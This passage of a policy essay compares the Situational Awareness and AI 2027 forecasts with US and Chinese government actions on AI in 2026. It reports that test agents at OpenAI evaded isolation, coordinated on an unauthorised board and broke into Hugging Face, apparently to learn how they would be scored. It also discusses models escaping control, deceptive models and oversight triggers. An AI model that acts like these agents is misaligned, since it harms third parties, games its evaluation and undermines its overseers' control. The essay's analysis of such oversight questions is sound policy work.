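- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains.

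No company has to take part, and the order contains no specifics on safety testing. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme for testing models before release, so Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overstates the change a little when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The NSA's role was new, and it made testing AI a national security job.

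Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration went much further and directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a more limited version of Mythos 5 that the company had just released widely. The directive covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic turned the models off for all its customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. It said that the security issue the government had raised did not justify the directive.

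Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, and that the export controls amounted to a licensing regime that might later cover other companies. Sacks had warned against such a regime. Trump had hesitated for weeks over a voluntary scheme because it might turn into licensing, but his Commerce Department then used its existing powers to introduce something close to licensing by letter.

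The administration lifted the controls by 1 July. Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, reports that the decision followed a government review. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. For up to 19 days, the US government had decided who could use one company's best models. This was control in the sense of the fourth step, but it covered only one developer and was mainly meant to keep the models from foreigners. Anthropic could still train new models.

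### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On 11 June, the day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. If that were literally true, Mythos would have been a frightening demonstration on a larger scale than any Aschenbrenner described.

A US official later gave the Associated Press a much narrower account, which Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

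The official's version is probably closer to the truth, because Warner was briefly relaying a conversation, while the official was drawing a specific technical distinction. However, the official was anonymous and had an obvious reason not to tell adversaries that American secrets were easy to reach. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Even what the narrower account describes would alarm officials, and it is easy to see how the stronger one spread.

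More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to withdraw the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, one security expert dismissed Anthropic's warnings as pure hype.

The signatories used such tools in their work and wanted them back, but their point about uniqueness fits the news that GPT-5.5 had caught up. It is a good argument against the directive, since keeping one model from foreigners achieves little if they can use another, but it is not a reason to be less alarmed. If several companies can build a model like Mythos, the danger extends beyond one company's product, and one company's safeguards will do less to reduce it.

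Senior officials' belief in AI also did not give the rest of the government much guidance. In June, agency technology chiefs told Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that they had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were quarrelling over who should lead. The White House was also losing people who understood AI during the months when it was most worried about it. Sacks had stepped back, and the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave.

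### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

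The break-in was contained and nobody was hurt, so it was not a catastrophe. But it raised a different concern from Mythos, which had made officials afraid of what people might do with AI. According to Raw Story, the break-in intensified their fears about models operating outside human control, the last worry on the officials' list in *AI 2027*.

On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with the companies on safety measures it would not make public, and that lawmakers were criticizing its strategy as "ad-hoc". By September, members of both parties were proposing bills. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

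Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that in mid-September Trump's administration was split over whether to rein in AI, and Trump was calling the warnings that it could wipe out humanity a "hoax". On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

That same day Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe its terms in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

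Five days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Trump did not explain what powers the force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He had also just ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". So far, these changes fall short of the transformation that Aschenbrenner expected the idea of superintelligence to bring to Washington.

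The United States and China also made their first arrangements for an AI emergency. When President Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played this down within days. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, saying America was ahead. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

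### How much of this was due to the incident?

The break-in explains some of these steps much better than others. California's lawsuit is about the break-in itself. The break-in was probably also the main cause of the secret work with companies and the new bills in Congress, which followed within weeks and dealt with the same fear.

The September accord is harder to attribute. The break-in was recent, and OpenAI had halted the release of another model over safety concerns the day before. But Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI in general, and much of it was about making data centres less unpopular. It took place five weeks before the midterm elections, so even a president who thought the danger was a hoax had a reason to be seen doing something. The channel with China depended on a summit that would have happened anyway, although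 the two governments would have been less likely to think of a hotline for AI incidents if none had ever occurred.

However, the vetting order, the NSA's tests, the near-daily meetings and the export controls on Anthropic all came before July, in response to a jump in capability. They included the only federal action in this period that took a leading model off the market. Nothing the federal government did after the break-in was as forceful, so the break-in seems to have had more effect on what officials feared than on how forcefully they were willing to act.

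The government's weaker response to the escaped agents may reflect missing powers rather than weaker concern. It could restrict Anthropic in June because export law already covered keeping technology from foreigners, but it had no similar power over agents that escape from an American company's test. That would fit the summer of 2001, when agencies acted where they had a procedure and hesitated where they had none. Still, Trump could have asked Congress for new powers, and he instead asked the companies to police themselves.

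Veld's version of the scenario, in which competitors are closely matched and an accident happens before any leak, resembles these events more than the original does. But the real accident killed no one, and by early December Congress had passed nothing like the testing law he imagined.

### An election and a secret about encryption

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates in both parties had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. An analysis in Transformer found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but found that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It concluded that strong legislation was much more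 likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

Neither forecast pays much attention to a change of party control in Congress. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to provide funding, and *AI 2027* gives it little role beyond issuing subpoenas. A change of party doesn't depend on AI capabilities, but it may put committees under the control of people who already believed in the danger and lacked the votes to act on it.

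AI companies told the US government about the latest jump before they told the public. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose the methods or name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record.

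This is much like the scene in AI 2027 in which OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council. Companies chose to tell officials about a secret ability, and the officials acted before anyone could use it to do harm. They could act within days partly because replacement encryption already existed and networks were already moving to it. So far, officials have acted only on the encryption, not on the models that broke it.

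### What China did

In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but there is no visible sign of this happening. The Chinese government has still taken AI seriously. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. That April Xi told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, and called for systems to warn of its risks and respond to emergencies. In August 2025 an "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices in key areas by 2027. These policies support the AI industry and spread its products through the economy. The spread of those products would probably matter less to a government that expected superintelligence to decide the next war.

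Chinese companies have also kept competing with each other. By mid-2026 DeepSeek and Alibaba each had models about three to six months behind the American leaders. *AI 2027* put the gap at about six months, so it was roughly right about the technology. In early December a model from a third company, Moonshot, outscored a new Amazon model on two coding tests.

FutureSearch noted in April that China was "noticeably absent" from the year's events and took this as a reason to expect it to matter less. China is secretive, so its silence is weak evidence, and where its companies get their computing power is better evidence. In AI 2027, most new Chinese chips go to one guarded site in China. Several real Chinese labs have instead rented American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely, according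 to The Business Times. The United States began to require licences for this kind of rental on 19 November. Although the restriction is American, Moonshot's exposure to it suggests that the Chinese government had not taken charge of the country's AI companies, because it would probably not have left one of the best of them dependent on chips rented abroad.

The AI Futures Project might reply that it estimated in August that the world was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. July 2026 is 15 months after publication, so at that pace the Chinese decision would come between about September 2026 and January 2027, and it is not yet hopelessly late. But political decisions needn't slow down just because software does, and by November the group thought AI research itself was ahead of the scenario. The forecast now looks wrong, and it will be hard to defend if China hasn't made the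 decision by the spring.

### How the two forecasts score

| Political forecast | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: terrifying demonstrations, for instance in hacking | Before The Project | Right about hacking |
| *Situational Awareness*: a sombre mood in Washington and talk of a Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Partly right; the President does not share the mood |
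| *Situational Awareness*: discovery of Chinese spies in the labs shakes officials | No date | Not yet |
| *Situational Awareness*: the labs merge and Congress appropriates trillions | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of it, but not overdue |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | Right, and more than a year early |
| *AI 2027*: China nationalises AI research | Mid-2026 | Wrong so far |
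| *AI 2027*: a company withholds a model that is a dangerous hacker | January 2027 | Right about withholding it, wrong about secrecy |
| *AI 2027*: AI becomes the White House's second priority | February 2027 | Not due; some officials are there already |
| *AI 2027*: one in five Americans call AI the top national problem | October 2027 | Not due |

According to most of the published scorecards, the forecasts did better on technology than on politics. Dubach found in May that Aschenbrenner's political prescriptions had largely not been acted on. FutureSearch gave *AI 2027* a more favourable review. FutureSearch's forecasters had been the most sceptical of those who worked on the timelines, and had thought the story far-fetched. After a year they found an "unnerving number of parallels" and moved their median forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

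Some of those parallels are good, especially the hacking skills that appeared as a side effect of coding. Others require a generous reading. FutureSearch compares the blacklisting of Anthropic to OpenBrain sidelining staff who sympathise with AI safety, but OpenBrain does that to stop leaks, while the Pentagon was punishing a supplier for its contract terms. A story with hundreds of details will always resemble the news in some places, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of those details came true.

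Both forecasts assumed more agreement among government leaders than there was. In *Situational Awareness*, officials who understand the technology come to agree, and in *AI 2027* the President ends up more suspicious of the AIs than most of his staff are. In 2026, the chief of staff and the treasury secretary were frightened while the President called it a hoax, and one adviser was able to delay an order for 12 days. The government's relationship with the leading companies was also much less friendly than in *AI 2027*. In less than 15 months, the US government hired Anthropic, blacklisted it, asked for its help, switched off its models and invited its chief executive to lunch.

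The public does not appear to have reached the level of concern in *AI 2027* either, where one in five people name AI as the country's most important problem. Axios reported in December 2025 that poll after poll had found deep concern about AI, especially among young people. But people can worry about AI without ranking it first, and most who worry about it also worry about prices. If a fifth of voters had ranked AI first in November 2026, it would probably have decided more than a few local races. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the share in the scenario reaches one in five only after months of layoffs and the leak about Agent-4.

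## Would a government that wakes up act in time, and would it slow AI or race?

Both forecasts put the US government in charge before superintelligence exists, but by very different margins. In *Situational Awareness*, The Project is under way by sometime between late 2026 and 2028, the intelligence explosion follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030. That gives the government anywhere from about one year to more than three. In *AI 2027*, the White House sees Agent-2 in February 2027, ten months before superintelligence arrives in the race ending, but the Oversight Committee starts work only in October, two months before.

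How much time a government needs depends on what it wants to do. It can get one model switched off within days, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Preparing The Project takes much longer, and Aschenbrenner wants a couple of years for it. *America's Superintelligence Project* spent a year just researching how to set up and protect such a project.

Governments can be slow to take even modest steps. Eight weeks passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos and Trump's order on voluntary testing. A delay like that after the leak in *AI 2027* would use up nearly all the time left before superintelligence.

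### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

Officials also have to act on their latest information, which goes out of date quickly during an intelligence explosion. If the President's last briefing on OpenBrain was two months ago, the company has since made six months of ordinary algorithmic progress at a progress multiplier of 3, or 100 months (more than eight years) at a multiplier of 50.

This overstates how far the models have moved, because the multiplier leaves out computing power. Computing power accounts for half of ordinary progress, and in AI 2027 it keeps growing at its normal speed. Total progress therefore runs at (multiplier + 1)/2 times the ordinary pace. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, close to the scenario's own figure of about 5.

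| Month in 2027 | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress missed in two months | Total progress missed in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| June | 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| August | 25 | 50 months | 26 months |
| September | 50 | 100 months | 51 months |

By September, a two-month-old briefing describes technology more than four years out of date by ordinary standards. To stay as well informed about algorithms as in February, the President would need a new briefing every 18 days in June, every week in August and every four days in September.

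The table assumes that the multiplier stays constant for two months, but in the scenario it keeps rising. The multiplier is 25 in August and 50 in September, so a briefing from the start of August would be about 75 months behind on algorithms by the end of September.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a multiplier of 100 cuts the time it takes to halve the cost of training a model like GPT-4 from a year to 3.65 days. But the cost might halve only five to ten times before the research reached its limits, after 18 to 37 days. At a multiplier of 50, the research would reach those limits after 37 to 73 days, so most of the available progress could happen within a two-month gap. The President has missed 100 months' worth of research, but the models may have improved by much less than that suggests.

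A larger uncertainty is whether progress will be anywhere near this fast. The AI Futures Project thought the advance it describes over 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. That would give the Oversight Committee between about 12 days and ten months before superintelligence.

AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted for most of the time since its publication. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put it at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, and after a further adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would take two years instead of one, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The committee's two months would then become about four.

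In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. But by November, the group thought AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date, so four months may be too long an estimate.

The effect of slower progress also depends on its cause. If AI speeds up research only half as much as the scenario assumes, every figure for missed algorithmic progress halves, and September's 100 months become 50. If superintelligence instead takes more research than the scenario assumes, briefings go out of date just as fast, but the President gets more of them and more chances to act.

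An official told in June that research is going ten times faster than normal can work out roughly where it will be in August, which partly makes up for the briefing being old. But acting on that estimate means making expensive decisions based on an extrapolation, which the US government was slow to do when Covid was spreading in early 2020.

### What eleven forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner treats a government project as inevitable and only its date as uncertain. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop whose participants were much less sure. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

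The workshop asked about a threshold called AIR-10, the point at which an AI system makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind. A project counted as led by the US government only if the government decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model.

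Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would be the one to do it, divided as follows:

| Form of the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A government-led consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
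| A company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| A company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

The consortium is close to the merger Aschenbrenner expects. Participants rated it the most likely kind of government project, but gave it only about a one-in-seven chance. If there were a government-led project of any kind, they thought a civilian department was slightly more likely to control it than the military or the intelligence agencies.

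Historical data implied a higher figure. The organisers had sorted 35 American innovations into five groups and checked which had come from government-led projects. The government-led share ranged from 23 per cent for past AI systems to 78 per cent for very expensive projects, and weighting the groups equally gave an estimate of 59 per cent for AIR-10. Most participants raised their own estimates after seeing this, but they still ended up far below 59 per cent.

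Four of them thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three thought the government would more likely acquire such a system after a company had built it. On the other side, three pointed to national security, particularly if China seemed to be catching up.

One participant also doubted that officials would find AIR-10 attention-grabbing enough to act on. This is a serious problem for any awakening prompted by what a model can do. A model that helps to make bioweapons is obviously frightening, but one that makes research ten times faster just sounds useful. The model that alarmed the White House in 2026 did so because it could hack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional emergency involving the same tenfold speed-up, and warns that a senior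 official might not know enough to see the danger and might dismiss a worried staffer's report.

*AI 2027* reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, four months before the Oversight Committee exists. The government has people on OpenBrain's security team by then, but it neither decides when the company trains a model nor owns the result. By the workshop's definition, the scenario therefore belongs with the 66 per cent of cases in which a private project reaches that point first.

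The figure of 34 per cent is very rough. Participants' 90 per cent confidence intervals ran, on average, from 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The definition is also strict, since a government that took control a month after AIR-10 would count as too late, even though that might still be well before superintelligence. The chance that the state takes control before superintelligence should therefore be higher than 34 per cent, perhaps much higher.

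### Protecting the nation or protecting everyone

A government can act in time and still make the danger worse. Both forecasts expect officials to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security, and securitisation theorists think this shapes what a government does next. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) explains their view that an issue becomes a security matter only when influential people persuade others to see it as one.

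They also have to specify whose survival is at stake. If the nation's survival is at stake, the natural remedy is to become stronger than the rival, but if humanity's is, the rival is in danger too and both sides have a reason to hold back.

In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to get the great powers to treat a danger, such as nuclear weapons, climate change or AI, as a threat to all humanity. He concluded that such attempts tend to fail when national security takes priority over the security of humanity. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union wouldn't give up its chance of a bomb while America still had one. The plan failed, and an arms race followed. Attempts to protect the ozone layer and ban biological weapons were more successful.

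According to *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023), Sears was largely positive about using the language of security to make existential risks a political priority. But he worried that governments would protect themselves instead of everyone.

Critics have applied this argument to Aschenbrenner. He worries about AI escaping control, but he returns most often to the threat from China, and he mainly wants to protect the United States and its allies. If officials believe him, they may start the race that he says is already inevitable, and they will find it harder to consider a pause or a joint project with China. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht makes a similar case against treating AI as a security matter at all.

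This is a good objection to Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only describing what will happen, because a forecast can change what officials do when they read it. But his essay deserves little of the blame, since the US was already restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022, two years before he published it.

Sears's cases also leave the cause unclear. Nuclear weapons offered an enormous military advantage, while the chemicals that damage the ozone layer offered none. Governments may have thought in national terms about nuclear weapons because restraint was already going to be hard, in which case better language would have made little difference. Superintelligence, like nuclear weapons, would offer an enormous military advantage if it does what Aschenbrenner expects.

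*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 25 statements about AI by government agencies, scientific and technical organisations, and the media. Some named adversaries and justified exceptional measures, while others described risks to be managed through ordinary regulation. The statements also showed a tension between protecting the nation and protecting humanity. They suggest that the national view hasn't already prevailed, but 25 statements are too few to predict which view will.

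Moving AI development to a secure site may make the officials in charge more likely to see AI as a weapon. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people who know a technology from their own work are harder to convince that it threatens their survival. People have no such experience of a system inside a classified programme, so they are more likely to accept an abstract account of the threat.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that the Chinese state treats AI threats as dangers to social stability and national development, and responds with broad regulation. If the Chinese government woke up to advanced AI, it might therefore restrain its own companies as well as race against American ones.

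### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this criticism. He thinks that caution requires a lead and that only a government project can provide one. A company that stops for three months to check whether its model is safe may be overtaken. American labs might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but they would have to coordinate. And if China has already stolen the weights, American caution achieves nothing, because everyone's safety then depends on how careful China is.

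He also expects a successful project to lead to restraint later. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own projects and accept safety rules.

Some research supports him on the value of a lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Leading American companies are now very closely matched. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but in February the AI Futures Project thought the real gap was zero to two months.

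The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* delays OpenBrain by about three months. An American company with a lead that short could not slow down alone without losing it. The United States' lead over China may be long enough to allow such a delay. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a measure that puts it at about four months, and suggests that the true gap could be larger. If every American company slowed down together and nobody stole the weights, the country could delay for three months and still be slightly ahead.

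That supports Aschenbrenner's argument for coordination and security more than his argument for a single project. A law that made every company stop at the same point could provide the same three months. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when the situation may change every week. He is probably right about detailed safety standards, but a simple order to stop training doesn't take years to write.

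It is also doubtful that a government's leaders would want to slow down, even if a lead gave them room to. To get money for The Project, its supporters would have to convince Congress that the country was in a race for survival, and they could hardly expect Congress to relax when America pulled ahead. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. In May 2026, Trump gave America's lead over China as a reason not to sign an order on testing.

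### Do milestones lead to races and disasters to restraint?

There is a simple argument that an awakening without a disaster will go badly. People learn how powerful AI is from a capability milestone and how dangerous it is from a disaster. Governments want power and try to avoid danger, so a milestone should make them race and a disaster should make them hold back. If this is right, the seemingly lucky absence of a disaster could lead a government to take AI seriously but race when it should slow down.

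Sputnik fits the argument, and so does the pattern of 2025, when a strong Chinese model mostly gave American officials another reason to build. But there are counterexamples on both sides:

| Event | Harm | Where governments saw the threat | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945, as seen from Moscow | Tens of thousands of deaths | A rival | Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme within weeks |
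| Sputnik, 1957 | None | A rival | The United States spent heavily to catch up |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very few deaths | Nuclear war itself | The superpowers set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Deaths and widespread contamination | The technology | Italy closed its nuclear power stations |
| Dolly, the cloned sheep, 1997 | None | The technology | President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks |

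In these cases, governments' responses depended less on the death toll than on what they saw as the threat. They raced when it was a rival, even after terrible destruction, and held back when it was the technology or war itself, even if hardly anyone had been hurt. Players in RAND's exercises likewise changed their advice depending on who they thought was behind the same attack.

Five cases chosen to make a point can't establish a rule, and some of the restraint required little sacrifice. Human cloning, for example, had no large industry behind it and no obvious military use. Stopping AI development would cost some of the world's most valuable companies a lot of money, so the same level of alarm would probably produce less restraint.

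National security can also be a reason for restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that the great AI powers deter one another from building a destabilising superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Leicht notes that the idea resembles nuclear deterrence. Governments could adopt it without caring about humanity as a whole, since each only has to fear a rival's success. But they would have to detect a secret project in time and sabotage it without starting a war.

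Whether a government slows AI or races therefore depends heavily on the kind of milestone that alerts it. Officials will see a model that excels at hacking as a weapon, and will want to have it and keep it from their rivals. If there is evidence that a model is deceiving its developers, officials will see the model itself as the threat. In *AI 2027*, officials consider stopping only after the memo about Agent-4, and even then the outcome depends on a 6–4 vote.

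A disaster could also easily have the wrong effect. If a Chinese group used a stolen American model to black out a city, Washington would naturally conclude that China was dangerous. For anyone who wants restraint, the most useful awakening would come from clear, public evidence that no company can control its own models, ideally found in both the United States and China at about the same time. The break-in at Hugging Face gave officials some evidence of this kind, and it led to talk of a shared incident channel but not to a slowdown.

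### Deciding on the response in advance

If officials will have little time and may draw the wrong lesson, it makes sense to plan part of the response beforehand. Wasil and colleagues divide emergency preparedness into detecting a threat, telling someone senior enough to act, and responding. To detect threats, they suggest interviewing researchers at the three to five leading companies regularly, perhaps monthly, and placing government auditors inside those companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. They also propose a dedicated preparedness office, regular drills, and a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency.

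They want written response plans with agreed triggers. They think the government should halt work on the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together within 48 hours of the first signs of an intelligence explosion. That is fast enough to matter even in *AI 2027*. Algorithmic progress in the scenario's September runs at 50 times the ordinary pace, so a two-day delay allows about 100 days of ordinary progress, while a two-month delay allows more than eight years.

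*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* applies similar ideas to a project the government already runs. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Teams would have to report at a level of danger well below the one that required a pause, so that leaders had time to prepare.

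The effective compute trigger has the advantage that reports become more frequent when progress speeds up. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, and a report is due at every fourfold increase, the interval Anthropic has used for its own safety tests. Reports would normally come about every seven months. At the total pace of progress in June of *AI 2027*, they would come every 40 days, and in September about every nine days. A quarterly report might come too late to be useful. The difficulty would be finding people able to evaluate a new model every nine days.

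Urgent news could travel faster still. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the average time for such news to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would help if a model were escaping or someone were stealing its weights, but it would have done little about Agent-4, because OpenBrain's leaders knew about the evidence and didn't find it convincing enough.

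Agreed triggers are more useful in a case like that. If the company and the government had decided in January which signs of deception would require them to stop using a model, the researchers would not have needed to win an argument for stopping in October, when DeepCent was two months behind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* goes further. It would require the project's leaders to show that a model is safe before each new stage, instead of asking worried staff to prove that it is dangerous. Under that rule, the circumstantial evidence about Agent-4 would have been a reason to stop.

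Whoever sets a trigger can usually remove it. Leaders who think they are losing a race will be tempted to decide that a threshold was too strict, and a new president can revoke measures that rest on a predecessor's order. A plan for stopping also may not lead to restraint. Wasil and colleagues expect the United States to nationalise AI development after the first 48 hours and seek an agreement with other countries. If China didn't join, the government might run its own project and try to deny China the means to compete. They recognise that such a race could leave too little time to make AI safe.

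*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* therefore recommends planning from the start for the possibility of giving up the race. The project would develop ways to verify a treaty, and a board of technical experts could block the training of a new model. Congress would have to give the board that power by law, which would probably be much easier before a project exists than after its leaders have begun to think they are winning.
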